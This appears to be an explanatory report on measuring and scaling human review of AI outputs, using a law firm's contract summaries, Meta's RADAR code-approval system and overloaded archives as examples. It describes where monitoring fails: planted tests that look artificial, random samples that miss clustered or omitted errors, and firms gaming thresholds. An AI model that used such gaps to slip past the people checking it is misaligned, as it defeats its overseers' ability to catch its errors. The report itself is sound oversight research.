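**Reviewers may behave differently when they know it's a test.** The best evidence comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of cases to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%.

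Those two catch rates, 70% and 88%, fall on opposite sides of the law firm's 77% threshold. A firm that tested its lawyers in a separate session could pass them on a score they wouldn't reach in their daily work. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how common cancer was, since people miss more of what they rarely see. But in the later session the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

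Forensic laboratories have the same problem. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, most of their proficiency tests are open, and the packaging and paperwork look different from those of real cases. Analysts may work differently on these tests, which may inflate their scores. Pistillo and colleagues give a similar warning about their own proposal.

The firm can reduce the problem by planting errors slowly. If it planted all 100 in one week, about 13% of that week's 900 drafts would be wrong instead of 2%, and the lawyers would notice. At ten a week, the share would be about 3%, though the test would take ten weeks. The firm can tell the lawyers about the programme, since the radiologists had all agreed to take part in a study and still didn't recognise the test cases.

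**Planted errors may look artificial.** At airports, threat image projection inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the mix of images in their sample, they found that 34% contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags and suitcases.

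Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected threats. The detection rate for real weapons could be lower, because a projected gun that appears to pass through the heel of a shoe is easier to notice than one that a smuggler has hidden. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum score for more training and don't let them return to screening until they pass a test.

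A planted error can also be too easy to catch, even if it looks realistic. Kwon mixed invented claims at three levels of difficulty into the material an AI scorer judged, and the scorer rejected all of them. Kwon concluded that the perfect score proved little about harder cases. Using the AI's own past mistakes should help, especially those that reviewers missed. Evans and colleagues did something similar by including some mammograms with cancers that other radiologists had overlooked a year or two earlier.

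**Planting errors can change how people search.** In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found more of the Ts when the researchers scattered extra displays with a T throughout the task and told them afterwards where it was. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the improvement depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that students had learned to look for the features of the more common letter.

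If contract review works the same way, regularly planting errors could make lawyers better at finding real ones of the same kind. That improvement might disappear when the test ends, so the firm would have to keep planting errors for its result to remain valid. If it planted mostly wrong dates, the lawyers might get better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing missing rights.

**Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone has thought of.** Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the 100 errors planted in the psychology papers compare with the errors in real papers. A law firm could measure a catch rate of 85% for every mistake on its list and not know whether its lawyers notice when the AI summarises an outdated version of the contract. Random audits can reveal new kinds of error, which the firm should add to its next test.

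**The firm may want to pass the test**, for example because a partner has already promised the client faster work. To improve the score, it could plant easier errors, reclassify serious ones as minor, or repeat the test until it gets a good result. A group just below the threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the firm lets the group try ten times and reports only the best result, that chance can rise to about 40%.

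It helps to write down the limit, the definitions and the scoring rules before anyone sees a result, and to report every attempt. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis code before the main experiment on AI reviewers. Kwon did much the same, but found that the final version of one scoring rule dated from about four minutes after scoring began. There was no evidence that anyone had adjusted the rule to fit the results, but Kwon reported the problem and stopped claiming that the rule was fixed in advance.

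### What else should be in place?

Even with a good catch rate, the client may not know whom to complain to or who can switch the system off. Konrad and colleagues cover such questions in Verification Coverage, a profile with six components. The last column of the table below applies it to the law firm.

| Component | What the organisation needs to show | At the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls inside the approved task | The share of AI summaries that are of supply contracts |
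| Verifier strength | Outputs have a check, and the check still works as the AI approaches the reviewers' ability | Lawyers compare summaries with contracts |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan can detect failures after release | Regular audits and planted errors |
| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | A named partner answers for the summaries |
| Contestability | People affected can get reasons and appeal | Clients can question a summary and get a prompt reply |
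| Revocation readiness | Someone can restrict or withdraw the system when set conditions occur | The partner can suspend it the same day |

Each component scores one if it is present and well documented, and zero if not. The lowest required score decides the result, so an organisation with five components but no way to withdraw the system would fail. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule because an average would let a strong score on one component hide the absence of another. Passing means only that the organisation may consider using the system.

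Konrad and colleagues apply the profile to several fields but describe their ratings as illustrations, not measurements. They rate medicine as strong on checking but weak on monitoring, citing a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices had a prospective study planned for after approval. For tasks with no plausible check, they would not let the AI act alone but would still let it support a decision by a named, accountable person.

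Verification Coverage doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Konrad and colleagues suggest tracking evaluators' accuracy as AI systems become more capable, but they set no minimum. A firm whose lawyer signs 900 summaries a week without reading them could claim a point for verifier strength because a check formally exists. Awarding the point only if the lawyer passes the planted-error test would make more sense.

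### When should the firm test again?

A new version of the AI is the most obvious reason to repeat the test, even if it is more accurate. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. With the systems at a lower security setting, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At a much stricter setting, they accepted 21%, because the remaining false matches involved people who looked more alike. The share of false matches they accepted also varied nearly twofold between four systems of similar accuracy.

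The stricter setting was still far safer overall because it produced about a hundred times fewer false matches. With a smaller improvement, the result could be worse. Suppose a new version halves the error rate of the law firm's AI to 1%, but its mistakes are subtler and the lawyers' catch rate falls from 85% to 45%. The residual error rate would rise from 0.32% to 0.58%, and the firm would no longer pass, even though the new version makes fewer errors.

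The firm should also test again if:

- it changes the AI's instructions or settings, or the screen that the lawyers use
- it brings in new reviewers or gives them less time per summary
- it starts using the system for other types of contract
- an audit suggests that the AI makes more errors than the firm assumed
- a client or an auditor finds a kind of serious error that the firm has never planted.

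Reviewers can also get worse without any obvious change, perhaps because they have grown tired or come to trust the AI. To detect this, the firm could keep planting ten errors a week and check the results every four weeks. If the lawyers normally catch 85%, they should find about 34 of the 40. The firm could suspend the system and investigate whenever they find 28 or fewer. A result that low would occur only about 1% of the time if their catch rate were still 85%, but more than 90% of the time if it had fallen to 60%.

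## Can reviewers check a sample instead of every output?

Checking a random sample is a good way to find out how often an AI is wrong, but it does little to stop errors, because most of them will be in outputs that nobody checked. An organisation that wants to review fewer outputs and still catch most errors needs *routing*, or choosing outputs for human review by their estimated risk or the AI's stated confidence. It also needs a random sample to find out what errors the routing misses.

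Suppose the law firm's AI gets 18 of its 900 weekly summaries wrong. If a lawyer checks 90 at random and catches every error in them, she will find about two of the 18, and the other 16 will go to clients. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about software at Meta, that blocking a random X% of code changes will, on average, block X% of the severe faults. The two errors the lawyer finds are still useful, since they suggest that about 2% of all the summaries are wrong.

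Now suppose she checks the 90 summaries the AI was least confident about and finds nine errors. She has protected more clients, but she can't conclude that the AI's error rate is 10%, because she doesn't know whether the other 810 summaries contain no errors or 50.

### How many checks does a random sample need?

If the AI gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

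(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons about small studies. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a large series, or 12 in 100 for a small one.

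To support a claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000, a lawyer therefore needs about 3,000 checks without finding an error. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. This assumes that she never misses an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the lawyer catches only 70% of errors, she needs 3/(0.7 × 0.001), or about 4,300 checks, which take 1,430 hours. The firm's own limit of 0.5% requires 600 checks if she catches every error, or about 860 if she catches 70%.

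Even a good system will often fail such a test. If an AI is wrong once in 2,000 outputs, its error rate is half the one-in-1,000 limit, but a reviewer who checks 3,000 outputs perfectly would find at least one error 78% of the time. Finding one error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the lawyer would then need about 4,700 checks instead of 3,000.

The number of checks needed depends on the error limit and barely on the number of outputs, unless the sample is a large share of them. A company with a million outputs can meet the one-in-1,000 standard by checking 3,000 of them, or 0.3%. The law firm produces fewer than 3,000 summaries in three weeks. Sampling saves the most work for organisations with very high volumes and the least for small ones with strict limits.

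### Correcting for the reviewer's own mistakes

A lawyer who audits a sample will also flag some summaries that are correct. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical testing, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few lines. The lawyer flags wrong summaries at her catch rate (d) and correct ones at her false rejection rate (f), so:

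share flagged = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the error rate gives:

p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a reviewer flags 6% of 1,000 summaries, and she normally catches 70% of wrong summaries and mistakenly flags 4% of correct ones. The estimated error rate is (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.70 − 0.04), or about 3%. Of the 60 summaries she flagged, about 21 are wrong and 39 are correct, and she missed about nine other errors.

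This estimate is uncertain. Even if the firm knew both of her rates exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 5.3%. If it had estimated them from 100 planted errors and 100 correct drafts, as in the previous section, the interval would run from zero to about 9%. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate, f, because most summaries are correct and a small mistake in f affects all of them. If f were 3% instead of 4%, the estimated error rate would be 4.5%.

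Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. They used the formula to estimate how common HIV was among pregnant women in an East African survey. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 women (5.3%), and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 women without HIV.

The firm can avoid most of this problem by having a second lawyer check the 60 flagged summaries against their contracts, which would take about 20 hours. If she confirms 21 errors and removes every false alarm, the firm only has to correct for missed errors. Dividing 2.1% by 0.7 again gives 3%, but the interval narrows to between about 1.7% and 4.4%.

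Either way, the lawyer must work as well in the audit as she did in the test that measured her catch rate. The same applies to an AI grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI grades, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because d − f is then close to zero.

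### What factories, auditors and litigators do

Manufacturers use *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by NIST, the US standards agency, the American military sampled bullets during the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

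In January 2026, the International Organization for Standardization revised its sampling standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). The standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so a firm could apply it to contract summaries. The firm would first set an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items it considers acceptable.

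In an invented example, a firm checks 80 of a week's 900 summaries and accepts the whole batch if it finds no more than one serious error. If the checks never miss an error, a batch with four wrong summaries, which is within the 0.5% limit, would pass about 96% of the time. A batch with 18 wrong would still pass 51% of the time, and one with 45 wrong would pass 8% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that a batch is within the limit.

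The standard deals with this through rules for a series of batches. If quality gets worse, inspectors switch to tightened inspection or stop using samples to decide whether to accept batches. If quality stays good, they can take smaller samples or, under a procedure that ISO added in the new edition, skip some randomly chosen batches.

Financial auditors can't check every invoice either. They commonly examine the largest items individually and sample the rest, often giving each dollar the same chance of selection, so that a $100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. The law firm could weight its sample by contract value too. This method is bad at finding debts that a company left out of its accounts, because an item with no recorded value has no chance of selection. The law firm would have a similar problem if it sampled statements from its summaries, because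 a termination right that a summary omits can't be selected.

In a large lawsuit, a legal team may use software to sort millions of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Lawyers can then run an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the documents marked irrelevant to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Suppose they read 1,500 of 900,000 such documents and find 15 relevant ones. That is only 1%, but it implies that the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents. If it correctly identified 36,000, it found 80% of the total, but if it identified only 3,000, it found 25%.

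An elusion test is the closest precedent for auditing outputs that skip review, and the same arithmetic applies. If the firm releases 700 summaries unread and 1% are wrong, clients receive seven of the week's 18 errors.

### Do these methods work for AI outputs?

A random sample can be used to estimate the error rate for any kind of output. If every summary from March has the same chance of being selected, the sample gives a fair estimate of March's error rate, however the AI produced the summaries. Using that estimate for April is much riskier.

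ISO intends its standard for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and says to apply it separately to each process. A new version of the AI can amount to a new process. The vendor may install one without telling the firm, and the lawyers would then be combining results from two different systems.

AI errors can also come in clusters. If the AI misreads a clause in one supplier's standard contract, it will probably misread it in every contract from that supplier. This doesn't matter if the sample is drawn at random from all the summaries. But suppose the firm checks ten summaries for each of 60 standard contracts, and an error usually affects all ten or none. The 600 checks then give little more information than 60 would, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 5% instead of 0.5%. Clusters also make forecasts unreliable,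 since one new standard contract could lead to a hundred wrong summaries in a week.

The most clearly false assumption behind sampling is that errors do similar amounts of harm. A simple count of errors gives a missed termination right in a $50 million contract the same weight as one in a $5,000 contract. Most of a client's losses might come from one or two summaries a year, which a random sample will almost certainly miss.

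### Routing by the AI's confidence

In one form of routing, which researchers call *selective prediction*, the organisation accepts an answer if the AI's stated confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise sends it to a person. A lower cut-off lets more outputs skip review but also lets more errors through.

The table shows how this might work for the firm's 900 summaries. The figures are invented and assume that the lawyers catch 85% of the errors in the summaries they review and reject 5% of the correct ones.

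| Confidence needed to skip review | Summaries that skip review | Errors among them | Errors sent to clients | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None skip | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.32% |
| 99% | 300 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.41% |
| 95% | 600 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.70% |
| 90% | 800 | 10 | 11.2 | 1.3% |

With a limit of 0.5%, the firm can let a third of its summaries skip review but not two-thirds.

Routing might also improve the review itself. In the second-last row, 14 of the 300 summaries that the lawyers review are wrong, or 4.7% instead of 2%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. The lawyers would also have three times as long for each summary. But the summaries that an AI is unsure about may be the ones that people find hardest too.

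None of this works unless the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In Ahuja's tests on long financial filings, confidence was barely lower for wrong answers. Omissions are a particular worry because missing a termination right, for example, would not necessarily lower the AI's confidence.

### When should a person decide at all?

Routing raises the question of whether reviewers should see the AI's answer in the cases they receive. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this with online volunteers who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used known answers to adjust these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were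 true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for every one. When that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When the AI was more confident, they were less accurate than if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the most accurate policy was to accept the AI's answer when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to have people judge the rest.

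They then tested five policies on new volunteers. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides? | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI help | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three AI ratings, like a traffic light | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
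| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Routing therefore beat both full automation and full human review, and more than halved the time people spent. Showing reviewers the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no significant difference, presumably because a probability near 50% contains little information.

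People also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this only modestly harmed the quality of people's own judgements. Overconfidence did more harm. Of the statements that first-stage volunteers marked as definitely false, 29% were true. This is compatible with the finding that radiologists followed wrong suggestions, because people can follow an AI too often when it is wrong and still follow it too rarely when it is right.

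Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best mix of AI and people would score 86.7%, with people judging 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. If people saw the AI's probability but made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, and did not test this with new volunteers.

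These results seriously challenge the view that human review can only help. But the volunteers were amateurs judging whether a claim was true, and a lawyer comparing a summary with a contract has more information to work with. The policy also aimed for the highest accuracy available without setting a minimum standard. At its upper cut-off, it accepted answers with a 31% chance of being wrong, which a law firm with a 0.5% limit could not do.

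### How Meta decides which code changes skip review

Meta already uses routing on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that approves some changes to the company's software without human review. Most changes written by AI go through these steps:

1. RADAR excludes certain code, such as open-source projects and systems subject to financial reporting rules. It also checks where the change came from. Meta's AI coding tool works from saved sets of instructions, and each set needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reversals or human rejections.
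2. A statistical model scores the risk that the change will cause an incident. For trusted sets of instructions, the safest 50% of changes qualify. For other AI sources, it is the safest 20%.
3. An AI reviewer reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and find no sign of a bug, security hole or other risk.
4. An approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

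Changes written by people face a stricter default, under which only the safest 5% qualify. Some qualifying changes can go live at once and get a human review afterwards, while others need no human review. Meta also approves some fixed, rule-based edits as a class, so RADAR doesn't examine each one. Parts of the company can set their own thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes.

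RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Their median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed.

The safety figures, though impressive, don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so even before review, an unflagged change would be about a thirteenth as likely to cause one as a flagged change. The safety figures also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not put into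 use itself.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that safety did not decline when Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after. The main question is whether human reviewers would have caught the errors that RADAR missed. Meta could answer it by sending a random few per cent of the changes RADAR approves to reviewers who don't know about the approval.

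Unlike a law firm, Meta tests its software automatically, releases changes in stages, monitors them and can quickly reverse a bad one. It often finds a faulty change within hours or days. A law firm's client may not discover a missing termination right until it tries to leave the contract years later. The firm therefore can't rely on complaints to measure how many errors its routing let through, and needs an audit.

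### A combined design

The firm could divide its 900 weekly summaries into three groups. The first would cover contracts where a mistake could do severe harm, identified by facts such as value, length and unusual terms. A lawyer would review all of these summaries, however confident the AI was. A lawyer would also review the second group, the remaining summaries where the AI was less confident. The firm would release the third group without review and audit a random sample of it.

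| Group | Summaries a week | Human work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm possible | 60 | Full review, 20 minutes each | 20 |
| Others with low AI confidence | 140 | Review, 5 minutes each | 12 |
| Others with high AI confidence | 700 | Random audit of 25, 20 minutes each | 8 |

This takes 40 hours, the same as spending two minutes and forty seconds on every summary. The firm would have to measure its lawyers' catch rates again for the first two groups, because the time per summary and the mix of errors have both changed.

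The firm should audit the third group more heavily before it releases any summaries unread. If the auditors catch 85% of errors, they need to check about 700 summaries without finding a serious error to support a serious-error rate below 0.5%. That would take about 235 hours, or six weeks of one lawyer's time. The auditors should check summaries that the firm didn't use to choose its confidence cut-off, and read each contract before its summary.

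After that, 25 checks a week are enough to detect a sudden failure. Suppose the firm stops releasing unread summaries whenever auditors find two serious errors within four weeks. If the true error rate in the third group jumped to 5%, the rule would have a 93% chance of stopping releases within four weeks. If the rate stayed at 0.3%, the chance of a needless stop would be about 3% in any four-week period.

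A slow decline is harder to detect. If the error rate rose to 1%, twice the limit, the rule would detect it in only about a fifth of four-week periods. The firm should also add up its results over six months. In that time, auditors would expect to find five or six errors at a rate of 1%, compared with one or two at 0.3%. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the firm will never collect six months of results on one version, and will have to repeat the larger audit each time or send more of the summaries back to its lawyers.

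## What happens when outputs grow faster than review capacity?

Sampling and routing save reviewers' time, but the review work still grows with the number of outputs. In the combined design for the law firm, the weekly audit takes about eight hours regardless of volume, but the number of summaries lawyers must read rises with the total. If the firm went from 900 summaries a week to 3,000, the human work would rise from 40 hours to about 114. An organisation that decides how much its AI produces can stop increasing output before its reviewers run out of time. A patent office usually can't, because it must accept whatever people send, and most of its remedies only postpone the overload.

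### When load exceeds capacity

*Review capacity* (C) is the number of reviewer hours available in a period at the depth the task requires. *Review load* is the number of outputs that need review (V) multiplied by the reviewer time each one takes (L). Reviewers can check everything properly only if:

V × L ≤ C

Suppose the firm now has ten lawyers who each spend 30 hours a week on review and take 20 minutes per summary, so they can check 900 a week. If 2% of the summaries are wrong and the lawyers catch 70% of those, about five of the 18 errors reach clients. If the AI then writes 3,000 summaries a week and the firm releases the extra 2,100 unread, clients receive about 47 wrong ones. The number of errors reaching clients rises almost ninefold when output slightly more than triples.

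The firm might not notice, because its lawyers still catch about 13 errors a week. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and nobody at the firm has seen any of the additional errors.

The firm could instead spread its 300 hours over all 3,000 summaries, at six minutes each. This would let through fewer errors than releasing 2,100 unread, as long as the lawyers still caught more than 21% of errors in six minutes. They might, but patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time, and a lawyer in a hurry probably won't read the whole contract, which is the only way to find an omission. The firm could also hold summaries back until someone has checked them, but after ten weeks 21,000 would be waiting, and reviewing them would take more than 23 weeks.

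### Why extra reviewers only buy time

Naito assumes that load grows at a compound rate, g, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity each year, equal to a fraction a of its starting level. If capacity starts at s times the load, the load catches up after t years, when:

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

The left side grows exponentially and the right side linearly, so the load always eventually reaches capacity, however large s and a are. If capacity is fixed, a is zero and t = ln(s)/ln(1 + g).

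Suppose the firm starts with 450 summaries a week, half of what its ten lawyers can check, and the number grows by 30% a year. The load exceeds capacity after ln(2)/ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. Doubling the team to 20 lawyers delays that by another 2.6 years. The firm then needs 20 more lawyers to cover the next 2.6 years, and 40 more for the 2.6 after that. Even a permanent 95% cut in load would delay the shortfall by only 11.4 years.

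The table applies the same formula to other choices.

| What the firm does at the start | When load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | After 2.6 years |
| Starts hiring one extra lawyer a year | After 3.9 years |
| Halves the growth rate, to 15% a year | After 5.0 years |
| Doubles the team, or halves the time each summary needs | After 5.3 years |
| Expands the team by 30% every year | Never |
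| Stops at 900 summaries a week | Never |

Halving the growth rate twice would delay the overload longer than doubling the review team twice, though a single halving seems no better than a single doubling. The overload would come after 7.9 years with two doublings and after 9.6 years with two halvings, which would cut growth to 7.5%.

### Which assumptions can an organisation break?

The mathematics is simple, as Naito says, so the result is only as reliable as its assumptions. The 30% figure is an illustration, though plausible for some institutions. Naito also calls V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis, meaning nobody has measured the load at which a real team's review starts to fail.

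The evidence is weakest on how long each output takes to review. Naito divides this time into working out what kind of statement the output is, judging whether it is right, and acting on the result, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate AI should reduce only the time spent judging. Naito suspects the total time per output will rise, partly because reviewers increasingly can't tell where a text came from, but acknowledges there is no direct evidence of this.

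A more accurate AI doesn't solve the problem either if it also increases volume. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency would still make 50% more harmful approvals.

Naito's most important assumption for the law firm is that outsiders decide how much there is to review. The argument covers only institutions with an open population of submitters, and therefore excludes, for instance, a hospital whose own staff use AI for diagnosis, because the number of patients doesn't depend on how cheaply the AI works. The law firm also falls outside the argument, because its AI writes only the summaries that the firm requests. The firm can therefore set a weekly maximum of C/L, or 900 summaries, when it approves the system for a task. The maximum should fall to 720 in a week when two of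 the ten lawyers are on holiday.

However, the firm's review capacity can fall for reasons it doesn't control. If its clients' suppliers start drafting longer contracts with AI and the reading time rises from 20 minutes to 30 per contract, the lawyers can check only 600 contracts a week. The firm should therefore recalculate the limit from the minutes its lawyers actually spend.

### Institutions that can't choose their volume

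arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteers to screen submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes on the archive's behalf that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The submissions in September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

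Boboris explains that one person used to be able to write only so many papers, so moderators had to restrain only a few people. On 1 October 2026, arXiv replaced that natural limit with a rule allowing each submitter two submissions a month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation tools.

According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that October. One month is too short to judge the rule, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But the rule limits only the person who submits a paper, not the other authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. In Naito's model, a binding limit stops volume from growing, but a limit per person does that only if the number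 of submitters stays the same.

SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, went further. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months, starting in November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on moderators.

Applications to the Japan Patent Office rose more suddenly. Naito, citing the trade publication Nikkei xTECH, reports that the office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the publication linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A single month doesn't establish a trend, and not all of these applications will reach an examiner, because applicants pay a separate fee for examination.

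These figures measure the increase in incoming work, but not how many errors reviewers missed as a result. Some of the extra papers and inventions are presumably good.

### Can reviewers multiply as fast as submissions?

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, adds one element to the capacity constraint, the share of checking that needs no person (m). In the notation used here, and up to a maximum of 100%:

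share of outputs checked = m + (1 − m) × C/(V × L)

In Gan's example, computers can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 60%. If volume doubles, that share falls to 40%. If computers can do all the checking, it stays at 100% whatever the volume.

Gan then looked at whether submissions had outgrown reviews at ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, or about 43% a year. Reviews grew faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, or about 48% a year. Each paper has had about four reviews since 2021, up from three in 2019.

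ICLR's review capacity grew at a compound rate, which is the best evidence against the assumption that capacity grows only linearly. This was partly because from 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, so extra papers brought extra reviewers. Few other institutions can copy this, since a patent office can't have inventors approve one another's applications and the law firm can't ask its clients to check their own summaries.

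It is less clear whether the reviews are as good as before. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.77 to 3.62, though most of that drop came by 2023. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the 2026 reviews in full, and without those each paper would have had about three reviews. Review scores have also become less closely related to later citations, but recent papers have had little time to be cited. To find out whether reviewers still catch as many errors, the conference would have to plant some, as the *BMJ* did.

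### Which responses slow the growth?

Most responses to overload change its level once. Only a few change how fast it grows.

| Response | What it changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hire reviewers or give them better tools | Capacity rises once | Load catches up again |
| Ask for shorter outputs | Time per output falls once | A shorter summary may leave more out |
| Make the submitter show the work | Time per output falls once | The submitter chooses what to show |
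| Charge by length or complexity | Volume and length fall, at least at first | Submitters expand whatever is free |
| Limit submissions per person | Growth slows if the number of people is stable | Co-authors take turns, and each submission gets denser |
| Limit total volume or review hours | Reviewers never have more than they can check | Someone has to decide who waits |

A one-off change can still be worth making. Suppose the law firm requires the AI to quote the clause behind every date and fee, and this cuts review from 20 minutes to 12 without lowering the catch rate. The ten lawyers could then check 1,500 summaries a week instead of 900, enough to cover just under two years of growth at 30% a year.

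arXiv has tried to make submitters do more of the checking themselves. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit a paper containing unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The archive needs incontrovertible evidence, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover comment from the model. A moderator can confirm that kind of evidence quickly, but an author who looks up the references and leaves the analysis unchecked is safe. arXiv also requires computer scientists to get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them, according to The Decoder. That helps arXiv's moderators by leaving the work to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers too.

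Asking submitters for more effort no longer works well, because AI does the extra work. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the computer scientist Narayanan, lists 50 kinds of messages and applications that take almost no effort to produce with AI. The strongest evidence on his list is an analysis by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing site. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, but the correlation between a letter's fit to the job and callbacks fell by 51%. A reviewer should therefore ask for something quick to check, such as a clause number, rather than a longer explanation.

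Fees have a mixed record. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a statement of what the patent would protect) after the fifteenth. Naito cites research finding that applicants filed fewer claims after the office introduced such fees in 2008, but kept the same breadth of protection. In the United States, where the patent office charges for extra claims but very little for extra pages, patent descriptions have been getting longer for two decades. The US office tried a firmer limit of 25 claims in 2007 and dropped it in 2009 after a court challenge.

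### Flow-by-Flow

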